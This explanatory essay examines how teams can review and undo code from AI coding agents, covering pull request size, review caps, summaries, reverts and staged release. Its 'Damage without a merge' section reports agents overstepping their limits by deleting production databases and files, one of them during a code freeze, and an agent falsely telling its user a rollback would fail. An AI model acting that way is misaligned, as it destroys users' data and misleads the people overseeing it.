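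The extra code doesn't seem to have hurt users. The economists found no significant change in bug reports per developer, and Woodruff concludes that review works as a safeguard under heavy load. A few days earlier he had argued that most teams rubber-stamp the extra code, but he withdrew that claim after reading the paper. He also notes that firms that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on outages.

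### Whether pull requests are getting bigger

Other sources contradict the finding that pull request size stayed flat. In the survey Kerner reports, 67% of respondents said that pull requests had grown. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* compares the same companies over time and finds that the median pull request grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, a 64% increase rather than the near doubling in its title. Jellyfish, which supplied Chen and Stratton's data, also found in *Better Code, or Just Bigger?* that AI-assisted pull requests were 18% larger. Pull requests at Assembled became 2.5 times as large, and Barrak and colleagues found that agents' pull requests for infrastructure code were about four times as large as people's.

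The largest gap is in LeadDev's figures for the study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Autonomous agents raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, which implies about five times as many lines per pull request.

These studies partly measure different things. Chen and Stratton estimate what happens to the average pull request at a firm after it adopts agents, including pull requests by employees who hardly use agents. Barrak and colleagues compare agents' changes directly with people's, but agents that disclosed their involvement also created new infrastructure more often, and new code tends to be long. The survey measures how many people noticed growth, but not how large it was. The August paper's finding of "no significant change" doesn't rule out a modest increase.

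Some agents' changes may also be narrower than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster, and suggests that this may be because the changes are more focused and limited in scope. That explanation is a guess, and it fits quick fixes better than large features.

A team that uses agents for most of its work will probably see larger changes, as Assembled did. But Chen and Stratton's result suggests that making changes smaller may not solve the problem. If reviewers send back more changes of the same size, limiting size won't restore the old workload.

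### Splitting a large change

An operator can tell an agent to divide its work into small pull requests, each with one purpose. The experiment with the Java game suggests that this helps when a change would otherwise mix unrelated things. Reviewers could ignore the reorganised code while checking the new feature, and they raised fewer objections to sound code.

Splitting changes into smaller pull requests doesn't reduce the number of lines to read. Dividing 34,650 lines into 20-line pieces would give a team about 1,730 pull requests a day. If a reader took one minute to open each piece and recall what it belonged to, that would add 29 hours to the 69 hours of reading.

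Splitting a change into small pieces can also hide the design. Suppose an agent speeds up a program by storing a copy of each user's permissions. One pull request creates the copy, the next makes the program check it, and a third lets administrators withdraw a permission. Each piece looks correct on its own. But nothing updates the copy after a withdrawal, so a dismissed employee can still open confidential files. A reviewer who saw all three pull requests together might notice the problem, but three reviewers who saw one each probably wouldn't.

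Engineers at Assembled regularly produced stacks of 20 pull requests for a single project by breaking large features into reviewable pieces. Wang calls this "the right instinct", but a reviewer who opens the fourteenth may know little about the design decisions in the first thirteen. Having a person approve a short description of the whole design before the agent writes any code would reduce this danger. Apache's rule that ideas needed review before commit, even when patches didn't, had a similar effect.

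Telling an agent to write less code is more useful for reducing the total amount to review. Wang says agents' changes tend to be larger than human-written versions of the same changes, so some of the extra lines may be unnecessary. An operator can tell the agent to reuse existing functions, leave unrelated code alone and remove anything the task doesn't need. Woodruff recommends generating half as much code, capping the size of each change, and reviewing one's own generated code before asking anyone else to review it.

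A team can check whether smaller changes mean less reading by counting lines as well as pull requests. After Assembled introduced AI approval, its lines of code rose to 2.8 times their level before agents, slightly more than merges did. The company was therefore producing more code, not just splitting the same work into more pull requests.

### Capping what is waiting

A cap limits how many unread changes an operator may have. Once operators reach the cap, their agents have to stop or work on something else until somebody reads one of the changes. Manufacturers use similar limits to keep unfinished goods from piling up between machines.

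By Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, the average wait in a steady system equals the number of items waiting divided by the number completed per day. If ten operators each have six changes open and the team reviews 15 a day, a change waits four days on average. With a cap of two per operator, at most 20 changes can be open, and the average wait falls to a day and a third. The team still reviews 15 changes a day as long as it always has something to review.

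For commit-then-review, the cap should count merged changes that nobody has read. If it counted only open pull requests, an agent could stay under it by merging quickly, and the amount of unread code would keep growing. The cap should also count lines, because a limit of two unread changes gives an operator a reason to make each one enormous. A limit of 1,000 unread lines allows two large changes or fifty small ones.

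Operators could still get around the cap by skimming each other's work and marking it as read. Urgent repairs would need an exemption, and people would be tempted to call more repairs urgent. A team could discourage both by occasionally auditing changes marked as read.

A cap slows agents down, and how much a company loses as a result depends on what the extra code achieves. If a firm's agents add 30% more lines without a significant rise in finished work, as in Chen and Stratton's August results, the firm may lose little. A company that depends on trying many ideas quickly could lose more. Nobody seems to have published a trial of such a cap with coding agents. A company could run one by applying the cap to a random half of its teams and comparing their finished work, waiting times and later bug fixes with those of the other teams.

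### Summaries by the agent

An agent can summarise its change for reviewers. A good summary covers what the change is for, which files matter most, and where the agent was unsure, so a reader can start with the risky lines. Osmani uses agents in a related way, to sort batches of incoming pull requests on his own projects before he decides where to spend his time.

Reviewers often lack context. In Kerner's report, 58% of respondents said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge a change's effects on the wider system.

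Most agents' pull requests already come with a description by the agent, according to *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026), but they often leave out the record of how the agent made the change. The paper lists seven things that reviewers want to know, including why the author chose this solution, whether alternatives would have been better, and whether the change is necessary at all. It proposes giving reviewers the agent's record of its work alongside the code. The record could show, for example, that the agent abandoned a simpler fix because a test failed. But a full record can be much longer than the change, so reviewers would have more to read unless they had a way to search it.

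A summary saves time mainly by letting people skip code, but it is only as reliable as the agent that wrote it. If the agent failed to update the stored permissions by oversight, its summary won't mention the omission, because the agent didn't detect it. Facts that a program extracts directly from the change are safer to rely on. A program can consistently list every file the change touches, every new network connection and every altered permission.

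Teams may find it hard to notice when reviewers are reading summaries instead of the changes themselves. Woodruff points out that time to approval falls both when people understand a change faster and when they stop trying to understand it. He expects pressure on reviewers to grow because, in Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding does. A team could test its summaries by planting the same defects in two sets of changes, giving reviewers summaries for only one set, and comparing review times and the number of defects found.

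### What an instruction can restore

An operator can make changes small again by instructing the agent to divide them, and can enforce this with a check that rejects any pull request over 200 lines. A volunteer might resent the extra work, but the agent won't. Somebody still has to make sure the pieces form a sensible design.

The operator can't use the same method to make changes few enough to read. An instruction to write concisely may remove some unnecessary lines, but if the agents then take on more tasks, the total will rise again. The operator has to limit how much the agents produce or find more people to read it.

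Finding more reviewers is slow because not every developer can review every part of a system. Woodruff reports that people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, compared with the 17.2% that random assignment would have produced. A newly hired engineer may need months to become a useful reviewer of the billing system, while agents keep changing it. If a team has five reviewers who know the code and can each spend two hours a day on it, the team can read 5,000 lines a day. If its agents write 8,000, it needs three more such reviewers and should limit the agents to 5,000 until it has them.

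## Whether a bad change can still be undone cheaply

A team that can't read everything its agents merge relies more on being able to undo the bad changes it missed. There are three kinds of undoing. Reverting the code removes the faulty change from the shared codebase. Rolling back the release puts the previous version back on the machines that run the software. Repairing the effects means correcting what the faulty version did while it ran, such as overcharging customers.

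Reverting a bad change can take much less time than dealing with its effects. Suppose a change to an online shop makes it email wrong invoices to 50,000 customers. A developer could revert the code in a minute and roll back the release in ten, but the staff might spend a week answering complaints.

### What made undoing cheap

To undo a bad change, Apache's developers usually had to revert only the code, because a new commit was in a development version that ordinary users hadn't received yet. Few later commits depended on it, and its author was easy to find.

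Continuous deployment removes the protection of the development line, because an automated system sends each merged change to users soon after it passes the tests. At Intercom this takes 12 minutes on average. A colleague there who replied as quickly as Apache's reviewers would be reviewing code that customers had already used for an hour or more.

This is equally true of code that people write. When Amazon's retail website failed in March 2026, more than 22,000 users complained on the outage tracker Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" and says AI wrote none of the faulty code. Fixing the website couldn't bring back the purchases people had abandoned.

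A company that deploys continuously had therefore lost this protection before it adopted agents. Other companies can keep it when they adopt agents. For example, Lopopolo's team at OpenAI merges agents' code first, but a person still creates each release.

### Later changes on top of a bad one

Agents have more effect on how much code is merged on top of a bad change before anyone reads it. If merges are evenly spaced, the number of later changes is the number of merges per day times the hours until the first review, divided by 24.

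| | Merges a day | Hours until first review | Later changes on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | 9 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Honeycomb's volume with a slow review | 70 | 12.6 | 37 |
| A very busy codebase with a fast review | 1,000 | 4 | 167 |
| A very busy codebase with a slow review | 1,000 | 12.6 | 525 |

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents, perhaps because Claude Code's were much larger. These figures exclude pull requests that no person reviewed. The wait for a review could be even longer after a merge, since nobody needs the review to continue working.

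A thousand merges a day is extreme but possible. CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for software teams, and each run is called a workflow. Schmitt (2026), in *5 takeaways from the State of Software Delivery Q2 Pulse report*, reports that the 20 organisations with the most workflows on their main branch, the shared copy that others build on, average about 2,165 a day. That is up 72% in a year, while a typical team runs fewer than two a day. One merge can start several workflows, so these organisations probably make fewer merges than the workflow count. Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, found that workflows for the top 5% of teams in an earlier CircleCI report took six seconds on average, which is hardly long enough to compile or test much.

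A bad change becomes hard to revert when later code relies on it. If nothing does, as with a wrong sentence on a help page, a developer can undo it as easily after 525 changes as after one. But suppose an agent changes a function so that it returns prices in cents instead of dollars, and gets refunds wrong. By the time a reviewer notices, three other changes call the function and expect cents. Reverting the first change makes the function return 20 for a $20 item, and the three newer pieces of code then charge 20 cents. Version control reports no conflict, because the changes are in different files. The team has to correct the refunds with a new change or revert all four together.

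If each later change has a 1% chance of depending on the bad one, the chance that at least one does is about 1.5% at Apache's pace and over 99% with 525 changes. In a codebase divided into many separate services, the chance for each change might be only 0.1%, which would make the overall chance with 525 changes about 41%. The number of merges therefore overstates the problem in a large, well-divided system. A team could measure its own risk by trying to revert a random sample of merged changes in a private copy, each a day after it was merged, and counting how many of the results still build and pass the tests.

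Bad code can also spread by being copied, even if nothing calls it. Viktor Farcic, a host of the podcast DevOps Paradox, points out in the podcast's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) that an agent asked to add a feature looks at how the existing code does things and produces more of the same. If an agent merges a database query that lets attackers insert commands, other agents may copy the pattern within hours, and reverting the original change won't remove the copies. People copy bad code too, but probably not as quickly.

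Sometimes no single change is at fault. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, the company's head of technology, describes an incident on 24 June 2026, when video episodes that Spotify normally publishes within minutes were delayed for hours. A scheduled job was competing with new episodes for computing power, a recent quality improvement had increased the power each episode needed, and a scheduling bug had cut capacity by about 10%. Spotify doesn't blame agents for the incident. But more frequent changes give small problems more chances to combine, and Singer warns that each release can look healthy while small regressions build up. To fix such a problem by reverting, a team first has to work out which changes contributed to it.

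### What stays after a revert

Some effects of a bad change last after the team has reverted the code and rolled back the release.

| Effect | What the team can still do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Restore a backup | The loss of anything users added after the backup |
| Corrupted data | Recalculate it from records that are still correct | Decisions people made using the wrong figures |
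| A leaked password or key | Replace it | Whatever an attacker copied while it worked |
| Messages sent to customers | Send a correction | Customers having read and acted on the first message |
| A published software package | Withdraw it and publish a fixed version | Anything it did on computers that installed it |
| A security hole that attackers used | Close it and search for intruders | The theft of data |

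Most of these problems get worse the longer a bad change goes unnoticed. Suppose a team keeps each daily backup for two weeks, and a faulty change slowly corrupts customers' addresses for three weeks before anyone notices. By then, every remaining backup contains wrong addresses. If a reviewer had caught the fault on the first day, the team could have restored nearly everything.

Rolling back can add to the damage. For example, a new version of a program may store phone numbers in a format that the old version can't read. If the team restores the old version, the old version will fail on every record saved since the release. The team has to convert those records before rolling back, or leave the new version running and repair it.

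### Damage without a merge

Most of the best-known cases of agents destroying data did not involve merging code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his production database, which held live data, during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. According to Fortune (2025), when Lemkin questioned the agent, it told him a rollback wouldn't work. He tried it anyway, and wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work". His posts about the deletion and the recovery are both dated 18 July. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes.

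PocketOS, a software company, had a similar accident in April 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased the company's database in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) says that three months of customer data vanished. Jer Crane, the founder, blamed several parties, including Cursor and the Claude Opus model it was using, while many people online blamed him.

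Backups don't always fully undo a bad change. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production environment for a test environment and destroyed the database, and the backups restored only part of the data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, draws a lesson about the risk of giving an agent unrestricted permissions.

Code review probably wouldn't have stopped any of these deletions. The agents acted directly, using permissions they already had, instead of proposing a change that a colleague could read. At PocketOS, nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds the deletion took. Review probably wouldn't have stopped the accident in SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* either. A junction is a link that makes a folder appear in a second place, so a program that clears out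 what looks like a temporary folder can delete the original files. These cases therefore give good reason to restrict what agents can do, but little reason to require approval before merge.

In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. Honeycomb says no AI has deleted its database, and credits barriers between components and "least-privilege access", which gives each person or program only the permissions its job requires. It considers a deleted database a design fault, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Backups also need to be somewhere the agent can't delete them.

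A team can use code review to reduce some of this danger. For example, if an agent has no access to the production database, it has to write a script to delete old records, and the deployment system runs the script after the merge. A reviewer can notice that the script would delete every record, but has to review it before the merge, because afterwards it may already have run.

Press reports probably overrepresent direct damage relative to damage from merged code, because a nine-second deletion makes a good story and a merged change that rounds some prices wrongly may never be reported. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

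Singer describes a failure that did come from merged code. An automated upgrade to a dependency (outside code that a program relies on) passed Spotify's checks, then failed in production and affected users. He doesn't say whether an AI agent made the upgrade. A human reviewer might well have approved it too, since an upgrade often appears in a diff as little more than a new version number. Spotify is strengthening its checks and expanding its capacity to roll back changes. It needs that capacity because its automated system makes the same kind of change across many services at once, so one fault could require a great many rollbacks. The system recently finished a migration of Spotify's Java services in three days.

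Spotify also now schedules automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the code. This precaution is easy to take, because an agent can merge at any time. If an agent merges a faulty change at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the fault can do harm for 63 hours.

### Agents as repairers

Those who favour merging first reply that agents have also made repairs easier. An agent can trace a failure to the commit that caused it and write a fix within minutes, even at night. It can also handle some of the complications that make reverts difficult. In the example with prices in cents, an agent could correct the refunds and check every piece of code that calls the function, which a tired developer might not do.

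How much a faster fix helps depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault. Suppose an agent cuts the time to write and release a fix from 60 minutes to 10. If an alarm goes off five minutes after the faulty change reaches users, the fault lasts 15 minutes instead of 65. If nobody notices until a reviewer reads the code 12.6 hours later, the agent reduces the fault's duration by only about 6%. Fast repair therefore makes merging before review much safer when faults cause crashes or set off alarms, but hardly any safer when they do neither, such as when a report leaves out some customers.

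Evidence from companies is mixed. According to Honeycomb, Intercom found that downtime from breaking code changes fell 35% while deployments doubled. Downtime per deployment therefore fell by about two thirds, but this could reflect faster repairs, fewer failures or both. At Honeycomb, AI sometimes found the cause of an incident quickly and sometimes sent engineers after "a confident, wrong answer". The company thinks it is too early to say whether AI makes incidents less severe. Lemkin might have lost his data for good if he had believed the agent when it said a rollback wouldn't work.

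In February, CircleCI (2026) reported that the typical team took 72 minutes to get a broken main branch passing its tests again, 13% longer than a year before. At 1,000 merges a day, another 50 changes would be ready to merge in that time, so a busy team would have to pause merging or keep adding changes to a broken branch. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, an article in CircleCI's newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), reports from 22 million workflows in August 2026 that developers were by then repairing broken main branches sooner. This is mildly encouraging, but a failed test reveals a broken build, often before users receive the code. A team can repair builds quickly and still take days to notice that customers are getting wrong invoices.

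A fix usually has to pass the same automated builds and tests as any other change, so slow or unreliable tests delay it however fast the agent writes it. In *The AI Multiplier Effect*, a survey by Harness, which sells software delivery tools, 79% of developers who use AI coding tools very frequently said they lost time to slow or unreliable pipelines, compared with 63% of occasional users.

The 2025 report from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on software delivery, found AI adoption "associated with increasing instability" (quoted in RedMonk, 2025), even though AI's relationship with the amount of software delivered had turned from negative to positive. DORA measures instability by how many deployments fail or need unplanned follow-up work, so the finding suggests that teams using more AI have more to repair. It doesn't show how long each repair takes, and it is a correlation in a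 survey. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvements that year were not huge. DevOps Paradox sums up DORA's May 2026 report on the return on investment from AI as a warning that AI without engineering excellence "just scales your problems".

Production recovery times for heavy and light users of agents would settle the question if they were split by type of fault and separated the time to notice a fault from the time to repair it. Such figures are hard to find, but a company could collect its own by randomly assigning similar incidents to engineers with and without an agent.

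### Releasing to a few users first

Staged release limits the harm before anyone starts a repair. The team sends a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and gradually sends it to the rest. Suppose a company with 100,000 users starts with 1% of them, and the new version has a fault that affects everyone who receives it. If an alarm goes off after half an hour, the fault has harmed 1,000 people instead of 100,000. In effect, the other 99% still have a version of Apache's protection, because the code is tried out before it reaches them.

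Gradual release works best for common faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, there is only about a 10% chance that anyone in a first group of 1,000 will encounter it. Gradual release also can't contain harm to something that all users share. A faulty version running for 1% of users can still delete a database table that holds everyone's orders, and one server is enough to leak a password.

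Frequent merges make it harder to trace an alarm to the change that caused it. At 1,000 merges a day, an hourly release contains about 42 changes. Rolling back the release stops the harm, but it also removes the working changes, and somebody still has to find the faulty one. Feature flags like Honeycomb's help only if the agent put the faulty code behind a flag. An automatic check could require flags for new features.

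A company can also let agents merge immediately but hold the release until people have read the riskier changes. Other agents could then build on the new code before it reaches users. Faulty code could still pile up in the codebase, though, and with a 12.6-hour wait the team would lose much of the speed gained by merging first. This approach suits a desktop application with weekly releases better than a website updated every few minutes.

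### Changes that can go in first

A change is easy enough to undo that it can be merged before review if it stores nothing, sends nothing, and is unlikely to have other code built on it before somebody reviews it. Documentation, extra tests and the layout of an internal dashboard usually qualify. So does a new feature behind a flag that stays off until a person has reviewed it, as long as other agents don't start using its code elsewhere.

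Reorganising existing code is a less clear case. It should have no effect on users, and good tests will catch many mistakes, but dozens of later changes may call a reorganised function, which would make it harder to undo. A team could let an agent merge these changes before review if someone usually reads them within a few hours, and require approval first if the usual wait is a day.

A person should approve a change before it is merged if it deletes or converts stored data, handles passwords or permissions, sends messages or money, or publishes packages that others install. Reverting such a change may be quick, but it leaves the worst of the damage in place.

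Engineers can make some of these changes reversible by delaying the effects that can't be undone. A program can hide old accounts for 30 days before deleting them, or hold a batch of 50,000 invoices for a day while someone checks a few. The delay has to be longer than the time the team takes to notice a fault, so hiding accounts for 30 days is little help if nobody reads the code for six weeks.
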